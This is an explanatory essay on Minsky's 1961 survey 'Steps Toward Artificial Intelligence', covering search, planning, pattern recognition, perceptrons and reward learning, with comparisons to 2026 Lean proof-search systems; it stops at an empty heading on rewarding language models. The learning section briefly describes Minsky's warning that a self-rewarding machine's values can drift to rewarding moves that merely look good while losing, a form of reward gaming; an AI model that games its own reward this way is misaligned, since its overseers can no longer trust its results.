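# Minsky's "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence" (1961) and the research agenda of the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory

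## What the 1961 paper set out to do

Marvin Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* surveys early work on getting computers to solve hard problems. It was published in January 1961 in the *Proceedings of the IRE*, the journal of the Institute of Radio Engineers. Minsky divided the subject into five areas (search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction) and presented them as steps in one argument about how a machine might handle a problem with far too many possible answers to try. He and John McCarthy were then building up the group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that became the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1970. The paper therefore has some interest as a research programme as well as a review, although Minsky and his later co-director, Seymour Papert, dropped the five-part division in 1970.

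Minsky, born in 1927, came to artificial intelligence through the study of the brain. His Princeton thesis of 1954 dealt with neural nets, systems of many simple connected units whose connection strengths change with experience. In 1956 he was one of the four main organisers of the summer meeting at Dartmouth College that set out to define artificial intelligence as a field. Melanie Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, treats the 1961 paper as a status report on that field four years in. Also in 1956, he joined Oliver Selfridge's group at Lincoln Laboratory, an MIT research centre funded by the armed forces. Minsky's *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition of the Early MIT Artificial Intelligence Memos* (1983) dates the start of the MIT group to shortly after he and McCarthy became assistant professors of mathematics. McCarthy wanted logical and mathematical foundations for reasoning,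 while Minsky cared more about how a problem-solving program should decide what to try next.

When Minsky wrote "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence", there was not yet much work in the field to survey. He opens with a visitor from another planet who has heard both that computers are dangerous mechanical brains and that they are hopelessly literal and dull. If the visitor looked for himself, he would find a few machines proving mathematical theorems "of rather undistinguished character", a few playing games and occasionally beating their designers, and some distinguishing hand-printed letters.

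The journal's guest editor, introducing the paper, described the field as being in its "starting transient", an engineer's term for the unsettled behaviour of a circuit just after someone switches it on. Many people were working independently, and the editor wanted one of them to pull the work together, add any theory readers would need, and assess the state of the field. Minsky also noted that papers on particular programs were piling up, but nobody had written a general discussion of the field's outstanding problems. He wrote that no accepted theory of intelligence existed and that his own analysis might be controversial, and he claimed only that his division of the problems into five areas was "convenient".

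### Where the text came from

Much of the paper's content predates 1961. In December 1956 Minsky wrote a Lincoln Laboratory report called *Heuristic Aspects of the Artificial Intelligence Problem*. It was never published in a journal, but copies circulated widely, and in the interview *Publishing "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence"* (2011) Minsky remembered it as "quite a hit" that he then spent years improving. He presented a second version in November 1958 at a symposium on the mechanisation of thought at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, near London. The *Proceedings* received the finished survey in October 1960.

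In the footnotes, Minsky credits the 1956 report for his idea of a problem's Character, the list of properties by which a program classifies it, and for a method of planning that uses such lists. He refers the reader to both earlier texts for his view of what intelligence is. The report had also suggested that a geometry program could check a doubtful step against a drawn figure, and by 1960 Herbert Gelernter and Nathaniel Rochester had a program working along those lines.

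In 2011 Minsky thought the survey had established the field as a serious one, partly because it had 300 references. The printed paper has 95 numbered references, so he was probably thinking of the much longer bibliography he published separately in March 1961. The survey reached a wider audience in 1963, when Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman reprinted it in *Computers and Thought*, an early anthology of the field.

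### The five areas as one argument

The paper relies mainly on two definitions. A *heuristic*, for Minsky, is any method or trick that improves problem-solving on the whole, even if it sometimes fails. Some of his contemporaries used the word as the opposite of "foolproof" or of "algorithmic", and he thought both uses were confused. Whether a procedure is heuristic depends on whether it reduces the work, not on whether it is reliable. *Heuristic programming*, his label for the whole enterprise, means writing programs that use such methods to solve hard problems.

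A *well-defined problem* has a systematic way to decide whether a proposed solution is acceptable. Proving a theorem qualifies because a machine can check a proof line by line, and so does a game with exact rules for play and scoring. Many things people use their intelligence for, such as writing a good letter, don't qualify. Minsky admits that most of the experiments he discusses are limited to well-defined problems.

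Checkers (draughts in Britain) can illustrate Minsky's argument. His main example of a game-playing program was the one that Arthur Samuel of IBM described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959).

In one sense, any well-defined problem that has a solution is trivial, because a machine can generate possible answers and check each one until it finds one that passes. This method is called *search*. In checkers, it means following every move, every reply, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Because the game is finite, the procedure would find a best strategy, but it would have to go through some 10⁴⁰ move choices, which is infeasible. The rest of the paper is about ways to reduce the amount of search.

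A program can search less by not applying methods where they have no chance of working. Any powerful program will contain several methods, and before choosing among them it has to recognise what kind of problem it faces. Minsky uses *pattern recognition* for this. Most of his examples are visual, such as reading printed letters, but the purpose is wider, and he judges a classification purely by its use: "Distinctions which cannot be exploited are not worth recognizing." Samuel's checkers program scored a position with a weighted sum of a few properties, including how freely the pieces could move, how far they had advanced and who controlled the centre. The program could then look a few moves ahead and score the positions it reached, instead of playing every line to the end. This example fits Minsky's definition a little loosely, because the program is recognising good positions rather than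 choosing between methods.

The basic rule of *learning* is to try first whatever worked before on similar problems, and the difficulty is deciding which problems are similar. Samuel applied the rule most literally by having his program store positions it had met and look them up again. The program improved slowly but steadily, mostly in the opening and the endgame. In the middle game it lacked what Samuel called a sense of direction, and could not find the quickest way to a win. Minsky objects to stored records more generally, because a large search produces so much variety that a program can seldom count on meeting the same situation twice. In his other approach, Samuel let the program adjust the weights in its score. The score applies to positions the program has never seen, so what it learns in one game has some bearing on the next. Learning therefore depends on pattern recognition to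 connect old cases with new ones.

With these methods alone, the machine still works forward one step at a time. *Planning* means analysing the problem as a whole and replacing the one big search with several small ones, for instance by solving a simplified version first and using that solution as an outline. This greatly reduces the work, because the possibilities multiply with each step of a search, so one long search has far more of them than several short ones combined. Minsky does not extend his checkers example to planning, but it could be extended. A player might aim first to get a piece to the far side of the board, where it becomes a king, and then to trade off pieces until the king decides the game, with a separate short search for each aim.

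Planning requires accurate predictions, and checkers makes prediction look easier than it usually is. Samuel wrote the rules into his program, so it could always work out what position a move would lead to. Outside games and mathematics, nobody gives the machine such rules. It would have to build its own model of how its surroundings behave, which requires *induction*: forming general statements or predictions that go beyond recorded experience. Checkers would pose this kind of problem if the machine were not given the rules and instead watched games with each move marked legal or illegal. It would then have to find a fairly simple set of rules that admitted the legal moves and excluded the others. This is close to the scheme Minsky thought most promising, which he took from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff.

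Induction is the least well connected of the paper's five topics. Search, pattern recognition, learning and planning all reduce the effort needed to solve a problem that someone has already stated, while induction concerns where the machine's knowledge of the world comes from. Minsky seems not to have settled how to join the two. In the summary at the head of the paper, he says that machines will need induction to build models of their environments if they are to manage broad classes of problems. In the introduction, he promises only "some rather more global concepts" of how one might obtain intelligent behaviour.

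### Intelligence without a seat

After describing shortcuts and classification schemes in four areas, Minsky asks whether he has left out intelligence itself. He thinks he has not. He is confident that people will eventually build programs with great problem-solving ability from devices like these, and that none of the devices will turn out to be the seat of intelligence. Programmers, he says, already know what it is like to look for the heart of a program and not find it. The high-level routines only decide which routine runs next, and the low-level routines that do the work consist of trivial operations repeated in loops.

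Minsky treats the word "intelligence" as mostly a label for feats that "we happen to respect, but do not understand". He compares it with "depth" in mathematics, where a theorem can seem trivial once one really understands the proof. He still held this view in 1983, when he described intelligence as a "moving horizon". He recalled that after his student James Slagle wrote a program that solved college calculus problems, the task soon stopped seeming to need so much intelligence, and people began to wonder why students took so long to learn it.

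This position is convenient for someone who builds such programs, because it turns a common complaint (that a program is only a trick, not thought) into a remark about the person complaining. But if a performance no longer counts as intelligent once it is understood, then no program that its makers fully understand could ever be called intelligent, however well it did. Minsky more or less accepts this, and calls the question of what intelligence "really is" an aesthetic one, or one of dignity. He mainly argues that our failure to find intelligence anywhere in a program does not show that computers cannot think, since we might also fail to find it in people once someone has worked out how the brain is put together. He says only that this "may be so", and he had no evidence about brains that would have let him say more.

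Minsky knew of perhaps one active leader of heuristic programming who took a strong stand against thinking machines: Samuel, who wrote the program Minsky admired most. Samuel took this stand in a quarrel with Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener had spoken to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in late 1959, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, and *Science* printed the speech in May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener argued that machines can go beyond the limitations of their designers, and that this makes them dangerous.

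Samuel answered in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except in the occasional malfunction (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Any intentions a machine appears to have, he argued, are the programmer's or are derived from them by rules the programmer set. In his view, anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

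Minsky replied in a footnote that the conclusion did not follow from the premise. He granted the premise itself, and his summary of the paper begins by accepting that a computer can do, "in a sense", only what someone tells it to do. But a programmer can write every instruction without knowing what they will produce, just as a mathematician can lay down axioms without knowing all their consequences. If someone set up an evolutionary system whose limits he could not determine, and it produced structures he had not anticipated and could not recognise, it would be odd to give him all the credit.

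That refutes the idea that instruction implies foresight. Samuel's main point, though, was about will, and Minsky answers it more briefly. He calls the argument circular because it presumes that machines have no minds. In the same footnote he sides with the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, for whom free will presumably means only that we can distinguish what we intended from outside interference with our action. Readers who accept this modest account of will can accept the second of Samuel's alternatives without much discomfort, but the footnote contains little to persuade anyone else. Minsky also conceded that machines had not yet shown much intelligent activity, so he was defending the possibility of machine intelligence rather than an existing example.

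### The future and the omissions

Minsky believed that the world was on the threshold of an era that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence and "quite possibly" dominate. But he said his purpose was not to guess about the future, and he gave no dates. He did make a nearer-term prediction in the closing paragraph. Engineers were starting to build time-sharing systems, which let several people use one large computer at once, and Minsky expected the resulting partnerships of people and machines to lead progress in artificial intelligence for a time.

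Minsky acknowledges that the survey covers only more or less self-contained problem-solving programs. It leaves out logic and language, as well as information retrieval, although he says that a machine acting on the contents of a large memory will have to deal with all of these. He also acknowledges leaving out the results in mathematical logic about what machines can do in principle, and drawing very little on the literatures of game theory, psychology and mathematical biology.

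The remaining gap is brain models, which is striking given the subject of Minsky's thesis. He discusses a few simple networks under pattern recognition but leaves out most of the work on self-organising neural nets. He did so partly for lack of space and partly because he did not think the omission serious. He saw research on nets as a study of how far a system could get from a small initial endowment, whereas artificial intelligence meant using everything one knew to build the most powerful system possible. He expected that nets would yield useful components but would "never threaten to compete" with deliberately designed programs in problem-solving power.

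## Search and planning

A program that followed every line of play to its end would face about 10¹²⁰ move choices in chess and 10⁴⁰ in checkers. Minsky remarks that even a parallel computer made of all the particles in the galaxy, running at the frequency of hard cosmic rays, would take impossibly long to complete the chess calculation. By a rough estimate, 10⁶⁹ particles each trying 10²⁴ moves a second would need 10²⁷ seconds, some two billion times the age of the universe. Minsky concludes that better hardware alone cannot solve the problem. A program must also use what its designers know in advance and what it finds out during the search.

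### Hill-climbing and the mesa phenomenon

Minsky points out that a program's ability to tell which of any two attempts is better does not by itself save anything over exhaustive search, because the program still has no way to choose what to try next. It also needs some relation between attempts that lets it use a good one to find others worth trying. He calls such a relation a *heuristic connection* and deliberately keeps the definition loose.

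Hill-climbing is the simplest case. For example, a program might have to get a meter as high as possible by turning several dials, when nobody knows the formula that connects the dials to the meter. The program turns one dial slightly, records how far the meter moves, and turns the dial back. Testing every dial this way shows roughly which combined movement raises the meter fastest. The program then moves all the dials some distance that way and repeats the process until no small change helps.

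With 20 dials, each round takes about 21 readings, and an extra dial adds one more. Trying every combination of ten settings per dial would take 10²⁰ readings, and an extra dial would multiply that by ten. Minsky therefore writes that the effort grows "in a sense, only linearly" with the number of parameters. The qualification is needed because he counts only the readings used to find a direction, and the number of rounds it takes to reach the top may grow too.

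Minsky thought that the trouble with hill-climbing on really difficult problems was usually finding any significant peak at all. Many people thought the main obstacle to machine learning by this method was the false peak, a position from which every small step leads down although a higher peak exists elsewhere. On the problems Minsky had in mind, most small changes have no effect, and the few others have a large one. He called this the *mesa phenomenon*, after the flat-topped hills. A program that takes small steps across a mesa wanders without learning anything, and steps long enough to get off it are too long for hill-climbing.

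R. M. Friedberg's program-writing program of 1958 generated random programs of 64 instructions for a simulated computer and ran each on a small task, such as computing the logical AND of two bits. After a success, it made the instructions in that program more likely to appear again. It learned a few extremely simple tasks, but took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance would have. Changing one instruction at a time was too small a step, because a broken program with one new instruction is usually still broken.

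Friedberg and two colleagues modified the system until it did only a little worse than chance, and they took this as support for their learning mechanism. Minsky thought they had only made the steps larger and more random, which would bring any system closer to chance. He also blamed credit assignment, the difficulty of deciding which instructions deserved reinforcement. They did succeed in a later experiment by breaking the problem into parts and solving the parts in sequence, without reinforcement.

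### The Logic Theory program and Wang's objection

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had already built a program around dividing problems. Their Logic Theory program, or LT, proved theorems in elementary logic from *Principia Mathematica*, where Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derive them from five axioms. LT works backwards. It starts from the theorem and looks for a statement that would imply it, and that statement becomes a new problem. Minsky sets out the loop roughly as follows:

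1. Take the next problem from the list. If the list is empty, give up.
2. Choose the next of three basic methods, which embody the rules of inference. If none is left, return to step 1.
3. Choose the next axiom or earlier theorem and use it to apply the method to the problem. If this completes a proof, stop. If it yields nothing, repeat this step with the next theorem, and return to step 2 when the theorems run out.
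4. If it yields a new subproblem, try at once to prove that by substituting expressions into a known theorem. If this succeeds, stop. Otherwise put the subproblem at the end of the list and go back to step 3.

LT eventually runs every subproblem through the same loop as the original theorem. It takes subproblems in the order it finds them, without estimating which ones matter. Newell, Shaw and Simon tried adding tests for similarity, simplicity and unprovability, but none improved its general efficiency much.

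Minsky wanted a program to estimate how far each subproblem would advance the main goal and how much effort it would take. He took one idea from Claude Shannon's machine for playing a board game in which one player tries to connect two ends of the board and the other tries to separate them. The machine represented the board as a network of resistors, applied a voltage across it, and played at the resistor carrying the most current, since changing that one would probably affect the whole network most. Another scheme, which requires less computation, allots each problem a limited amount of effort and divides it among the subproblems.

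The logician Hao Wang thought LT was the wrong approach. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960), he noted that LT had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia*. His own program, on an IBM 704, proved all 52 in under five minutes, including the time for input and printing. LT took 12 minutes to prove theorem 2.45 (if "P or Q" is false, then P is false), while Wang's program took about three seconds. LT ran on a different computer, and most of its failures came when it ran out of time or memory, but the difference in method mattered more.

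Wang's procedure involves no guessing. It writes the assumptions to the left of an arrow and the conclusion to the right, then removes the logical connectives one at a time by fixed rules. Theorem 2.45 starts as:

not-(P or Q) → not-P

Removing a "not" moves the statement to the other side of the arrow, so two removals give P → (P or Q). Removing the "or" leaves P → P, Q. This line is valid because P appears on both sides, which finishes the proof. Some rules produce two lines to check, but each has fewer connectives than the line it came from, so the process always ends in a proof or a disproof.

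Newell, Shaw and Simon had defended heuristic methods by comparing their program, LT, with an exhaustive procedure that would have taken thousands of years on theorem 2.45. Wang thought it hardly fair to argue for heuristics by comparing them with such an inefficient method. He likened their approach to killing a chicken with a butcher's knife, and wrote that they had failed even to kill the chicken.

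Minsky accepted that systematic procedures are preferable where they exist. But he thought Wang had missed the purpose of LT, whose creators cared less about these theorems than about solving difficult problems in general. Wang's program could not use earlier results, so Minsky expected its performance to degrade rapidly at some level of complexity. The program also did so well on this set of theorems that Wang never had to decide when to give up on an approach, a question that would return in real mathematics.

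Wang plainly won the argument over whether LT was a good way to prove these theorems, but he and Minsky were closer on what to do next than the tone of the dispute suggests. Wang agreed that partial strategies would be worth studying where no efficient general procedure exists, as in number theory, but wanted to wait until work reached such areas. Minsky expected a program for real mathematics to need both Wang's mathematical sophistication and LT's heuristics. Davis (2001) writes in *The Early History of Automated Deduction* that Wang had not quite understood what LT was for, and that Newell, Shaw, and Simon invited the attack by implying that the only alternative was an absurd procedure, when a simple one had been implicit in Emil Post's work since 1921.

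### What a plan saves

LT finds its subproblems one step at a time. A planner picks intermediate goals well ahead, and Minsky calculates how much such goals can reduce the search. If a proof takes 20 steps and the program has 10 options at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences to try. If the program has four evenly spaced intermediate goals along the proof, it needs only five searches of four steps each, with at most 10⁴ trials per search, or 5 × 10⁴ in all. In general, dividing a search of d steps with b options each into k equal parts reduces b^d trials to k × b^(d/k), so the saving grows exponentially with the length of the problem.

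He adds that even if the program failed 10⁶ times before it succeeded, it would still have reduced the search by a factor of perhaps 10¹⁰. This is slightly generous, though his conclusion holds either way. If each failed plan takes 5 × 10⁴ trials, a million of them take 5 × 10¹⁰, and the gain is 2 × 10⁹, a fifth of his figure. The gain is 10¹⁰ if the program drops each bad plan after one failed search of 10⁴ trials.

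The calculation assumes that the program can find useful intermediate goals, which Minsky calls "islands", and it leaves out the work of finding them. Suppose only one sequence of steps leads to the theorem, and the program picks its islands blindly from the statements it could reach. The chance that all four lie on the right path is 1 in 10¹⁶. At 10⁴ trials or more per plan, the program is back to 10²⁰ trials or more. The saving therefore comes from knowledge of the subject. Even poor knowledge can save many trials, since a planner that succeeds once in a million attempts is ten billion times better than chance.

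Minsky suggests several sources of islands, including the solution to a simplified version of the problem. Mathematicians work this way when they assume that all their integrals and limits converge and justify the steps later. A program can also test a proposed island in a more familiar setting before relying on it, as Gelernter and Rochester's geometry program did with its figures.

### Matching problems to methods

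A program could also plan using what it knows about its own methods. In the simplest case, it works out a problem's Character and looks in a table for methods that tend to work on problems of that kind. The entries might come from the programmer or from experience. This table helps the program choose its next step, but to plan further ahead, the program must also predict what kind of problem each method will leave. Minsky therefore turns the table into a matrix, with rows for the type of problem before a method is applied and columns for the type afterwards. Each entry names a method that usually makes that change.

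School algebra gives a small example. Let type 1 be a word problem, type 2 an equation, and type 3 an equation with x alone on one side. Translating turns type 1 into type 2, and rearranging turns type 2 into type 3, but no single method turns type 1 into type 3. With 1 for "a method exists" and 0 for "none", the matrix and its square are:

```
       0  1  0              0  0  1
M  =   0  0  1       M² =   0  0  0
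       0  0  0              0  0  0
```

The top right entry of M² is the product of the first row of M and its third column, (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 1. The middle term is 1 because one method leads from type 1 to type 2 and another from type 2 to type 3, so the entry represents a two-step plan, translate and then rearrange. Higher powers of the matrix represent longer plans and take little computation. If the program also puts 1s on the diagonal, so that each type leads to itself, squaring the matrix five times covers every plan of up to 32 steps.

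Each entry is only a prediction. A Character leaves out detail, so two problems with the same Character can behave differently. For example, translating a word problem may produce an equation that rearranging cannot solve. If each entry were right nine times in ten, and the errors were independent, a two-step plan would work 81% of the time, a ten-step plan 35% and a 20-step plan 12%. Minsky expected reliability to fall rapidly as plans grew longer. He still thought the program would do far better than exhaustive search, and his subgoal arithmetic supports this, since even a plan that works one time in eight is much better than a search that takes 10²⁰ trials.

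Newell, Shaw and Simon's General Problem Solver (GPS), which grew out of LT, uses a similar table but classifies pairs. It compares the present state with the goal, picks a difference, and looks up a method that reduces it. In one example it has to turn "S and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and S". The first difference is that S is on the wrong side of the "and", so GPS looks under "change position" and swaps the two sides. Next it finds an "if … then" where the goal has an "or", looks under "change connective", and rewrites that part as "P or Q". A last change of position turns this into "Q or P", which matches the goal.

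Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, describes a core program with no subject-specific content and a separate package for each kind of task. There were two packages, one for logic and one for the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing puzzle. Anyone adding a third had to supply the operators, the differences in order of importance, and the table connecting them. GPS organised its work in a general way, but people still provided the knowledge that kept the search short. GPS's developers proposed applying it to the problem of finding its own differences. Minsky welcomed the proposal but doubted that differences as crude as the existing ones could support a plan several steps long.

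### Proof search in 2026

Minsky's general recipe for planning is to form a plan, try its steps in order, and change the plan when a step fails. If a step looks too difficult, it is treated as a new problem and the whole procedure is applied to it. *FormaTheoria* (2026) presents a system for long mathematical proofs that works in nearly this way. One AI agent tries to prove a statement, and when the statement is too hard, another agent divides it into simpler lemmas. The system records the lemmas in a graph and marks each as proposed, proved or pruned (judged not viable by the proving agent).

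The system writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every proof. Wang had suggested in 1960 that work like his might lead to mechanical checks of new mathematics, much like debugging a program. People and programs using Lean mostly work backwards from the goal, as LT did. They use commands called *tactics*, which replace the current goal with new ones until none remain. Lean also accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so a prover can write down its islands, check that the theorem follows from them, and then try to prove each one. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) lists several systems that do this. *SCOPE* (2026) cites DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as evidence that a language model can learn to divide proofs into subgoals.

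Learning is the main departure from the programs of 1961. In *NanoProof* (2026), two trained models guide the search, a policy model that proposes tactics and a critic that assesses goals. They replace the hand-written table that Newell, Shaw and Simon used. Some guidance is still written by hand. The instructions to the model in *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) include proving the two halves of an "and" separately, using induction on recursive structures, and breaking an equation A = D into A = B, B = C and C = D. These instructions are a small Character-Method table in English, and B and C are islands in Minsky's sense, although the model has to find them itself.

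Minsky's arithmetic also requires that the short searches be independent, so that the steps they take add instead of multiplying. *NanoProof* describes cases where they are not independent, because two goals share a quantity that the proof has not yet fixed. If one goal is to show that some number x is even and the other is to show that the same x is prime, a program that proves the first by choosing x = 4 can no longer prove the second.

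The mesa phenomenon persists as well. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) points out that Lean can verify a step that does nothing to complete the proof. A prover can therefore take many correct steps without getting closer to a proof, and training usually rewards only the finished proof. Developers get round this by hill-climbing instead on the numerical weights of the model that writes the proofs, where a small change slightly alters the probability of each proof the model might write. Minsky had allowed that hill-climbing might still be feasible "with a different heuristic connection", and the weights provide one. He did not expect hill-climbing, or any other single mechanism, to be enough for an efficient general problem-solver.

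A recent proof fits Minsky's scheme less neatly. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point where the smooth solution breaks down, in finite time. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the effort grew from roughly 100 AI agents to as many as 10,000 and cost millions of dollars in computing. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. Even if each token counted as a separate trial, that would be about a billionth of the 10²⁰ trials in Minsky's small example, so computing on this scale would still have been far too little for blind search.

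According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents reached their result after about 88 hours, and formalizing and verifying it in Lean took another 17. The formal check therefore seems to have confirmed the discovery more than guided it, whereas LT tested every step against fixed rules as it went. OpenAI's disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May was similar in this respect. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the disproof came from a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not tailored to search through proof strategies.

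The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were using language models on closely related questions, provide a clearer case of planning with a simplified problem. They first proved that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down. Scientific American calls this a key step towards Navier–Stokes. But people chose that simplification, so the case is little evidence of whether a machine could find one on its own.

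All these results concern well-defined problems. Extra attempts should help less with a task such as writing a good letter, which has no mechanical check, because a program that cannot tell which of two drafts is better gains little from producing more.

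## Pattern recognition, learning and induction

A table of methods is useful only to a program that can recognise types of problem. Minsky explains recognition mainly using the example of printed and handwritten characters, the case researchers had studied most.

### From templates to descriptions

The simplest recognition program stores one ideal picture, or template, for each letter. It removes differences in size and position, for example by enlarging a new figure until it touches all three sides of a fixed triangle, and then picks the template that fits best. Minsky thought this could work acceptably for print, where every "e" comes from the same piece of type. But no picture can serve as the template for a class such as "figures with an even number of separate parts", because its members don't have to look alike.

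Another approach is to run a fixed series of yes-or-no tests on a figure and list the results as its Character. If the tests are "made of straight lines", "connected" and "contains a loop", a square has the Character (1, 1, 1) and a circle (0, 1, 1). Oliver Selfridge proposed that the machine find useful tests itself. It would combine simple operations, such as keeping only the edges or only the corners, into a sequence and count the points that remained. After trying random sequences on labelled A's and O's, it would discard those that failed to separate the letters and build new ones resembling those that succeeded.

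With sloppy handwriting no single test is reliable, so the program has to combine them. Minsky's rule is to choose the class with the highest score:

```
score = (how common the class is)
        × p        for each property the figure has
        × (1 − p)  for each property it lacks
```

Here p is the probability that a member of the class has the property. Suppose 80% of handwritten A's contain a closed loop and 90% contain a straight line, while 90% of O's contain a closed loop and 20% contain a straight line. A new letter has a straight line but no closed loop. If the two letters are equally common, A scores 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09 and O scores 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01, so "A" is the better guess by nine to one. On a page with ten O's for every A, "O" would be the slightly better guess.

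The multiplication is valid only if the properties are independent within each class, which Minsky calls a very strong condition. People who leave their loops open may also bend their straight lines, in which case the rule counts the same carelessness twice. A program could avoid the assumption by storing a probability for every combination of properties, but 30 properties have over a billion combinations.

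Property lists also cope badly with scenes. A machine that can recognise a chair and a table ought to be able to report that a picture contains both, and a fixed list of tests on the whole picture has no natural way to do that. Minsky wanted descriptions that name the parts and the relations between them, such as:

```
inside(rectangle, above(circle, triangle))
```

This stands for a rectangle that contains a circle above a triangle. Any part can itself be a description of the same form, so a program could describe very complicated pictures by applying the same few recognition methods to one part after another. To do so, it must be able to restrict its analysis to one part of the picture at a time.

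### The limits of the perceptron

The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, had no such ability. Each of its units added and subtracted signals from randomly chosen points of a picture and fired if the total passed a threshold. A weighted sum of the units' outputs decided the answer. Taking logarithms turns Minsky's product of probabilities into the same kind of sum, and he thought this was the valuable part of the scheme. Rosenblatt also had a rule for adjusting the weights after each labelled example. As *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) explains, the rule finds correct weights in a finite number of steps if such weights exist.

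Minsky doubted that nets of randomly connected units could recognise interesting patterns, because the units were very unlikely to detect anything abstract and the final sum could only add up what they detected separately. He wrote that such nets could "probably never" recognise the class of figures with two separate parts.

Minsky had no proof in 1961. He and Papert supplied one in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967) and developed the theory in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They defined the *order* of a property as the smallest k for which a perceptron can compute it using units that each depend on at most k points. Convexity has order at most 3, because a perceptron can test it with one unit for each pair of points, which fires if both points belong to the figure and their midpoint does not. The figure is convex if no unit fires.

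Parity, whether the number of black points is odd, is much harder. It doesn't depend on which points are black, so one can average the weights to make the perceptron's score depend only on how many are black. If each unit depends on at most k points, that score is a polynomial of degree k or less. The score must change sign each time the number of black points rises by one, so it must change sign 100 times on a picture of 100 points. A polynomial of degree k can change sign at most k times, so at least one unit has to depend on all 100 points.

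The order of connectedness also grows without limit as the picture gets larger, so a perceptron whose units each depend on a limited number of points cannot reliably tell one connected figure from two separate ones, however long it trains. A program that traces the figure's boundary step by step can tell them apart using only about 40 symbols of memory for a picture of a million points.

These theorems support Minsky's example, but they depend on the limit on the units. Rosenblatt had proved that a perceptron without this limit can solve any classification problem whose training examples do not contradict one another. However, in *Rosenblatt's first theorem and frugality of deep learning*, Kirdin, Sidorov and Zolotykh (2022) built a perceptron for a maze problem whose number of units grew exponentially, while quadratic growth was enough for a network with more layers.

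Extra layers help with parity too. One layer can find the parity of each pair of points, the next can combine those results in pairs, and so on. Eight points take three layers, and no step has more than two inputs. *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016) makes the general point that a layered network can achieve high order at the top with low-order units.

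### Learning from reward

For learning, Minsky starts with an animal that must turn left or right. Let p be the probability that it turns right, which is what the trainer wants. After a reward and after a failure, p changes as follows:

```
reward:   p(n+1) = θ p(n) + (1 − θ)
failure:  p(n+1) = θ p(n)
```

The constant θ (theta) lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more slowly the animal learns. Starting from an even chance, three rewards and then a failure give:

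| | Start | Reward | Reward | Reward | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.595 | 0.636 | 0.572 |
| θ = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.469 |

With θ at 0.5, the animal learns fast, but one failure wipes out everything it gained. This value suits a changing environment, while a higher one suits a noisy environment.

Minsky thought this kind of learning led to a poor strategy. Suppose right is the correct turn 70% of the time, and each trial moves p towards whichever turn was correct. The animal ends up turning right about 70% of the time, which makes it correct on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of trials, whereas always turning right would make it correct on 70%. He expected gradual, statistical learning to survive in programs "mainly by default". He thought an intelligent learner should often be able to learn something definite from a single experience.

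A trainer who rewards only complete solutions gives no guidance on a hard problem. Minsky therefore adds a unit that learns which signals have usually accompanied reward and issues rewards when those signals recur. A chess machine might learn to reward itself for winning a piece. If still earlier signals can also come to trigger these rewards, the machine can learn chains of subproblems and eventually do without the trainer. Minsky also suggests rewarding accurate predictions, with extra reward for novel ones, which might produce a sort of curiosity.

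Minsky warned, however, that the values of such a machine may drift to a "nonadaptive" condition. The unit learns partly from its own output, so a mistake can reinforce itself. The chess machine might go from valuing captured pieces to valuing threats of capture, and then to valuing moves that merely look like threats, all while losing its games.

### Credit assignment

A game of chess might involve a million internal decisions and end in one result. Dividing the credit equally among the decisions is reasonable if they contribute more or less independently, as a perceptron's weights do. Minsky expected the running times to become "fantastic" when decisions build on one another. He thought many people working on neural nets did not feel the urgency of this problem.

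Samuel's checkers program adjusted its scoring formula during play, without waiting for the result of the game. At each move it scored the position directly, then scored it again by looking ahead and assuming that each side would choose its best replies. If the direct score was 5 and the look-ahead score was 8, the gap of +3 meant that the formula had undervalued the position, and the program used such gaps to correct the formula's weights. Because both scores came from the same formula, the formula could become consistent without becoming good at judging positions. Samuel guarded against this by giving the advantage in pieces a large weight that the program could not change.

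Friedberg's program-writing machine did far worse than chance. It could learn only from the result of a whole program, and an instruction that helps in one program can ruin another. Minsky thought it made sense to assign credit only to groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines.

Minsky's main remedy, which he took from Newell, was to define success locally. When a program achieves a goal, it reinforces the subgoals that led there, so it can learn many things from one game. His other remedy was a graded training sequence, in which the program can solve each new problem with a simple combination of methods from earlier ones. The early problems must be chosen carefully, because a machine that has recorded its experience in terms of poor properties must later translate those records or abandon them. The only alternatives Minsky saw to such a sequence were "advanced resources,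 given initially" and exploration on the scale of biological evolution.

### Rewarding language models

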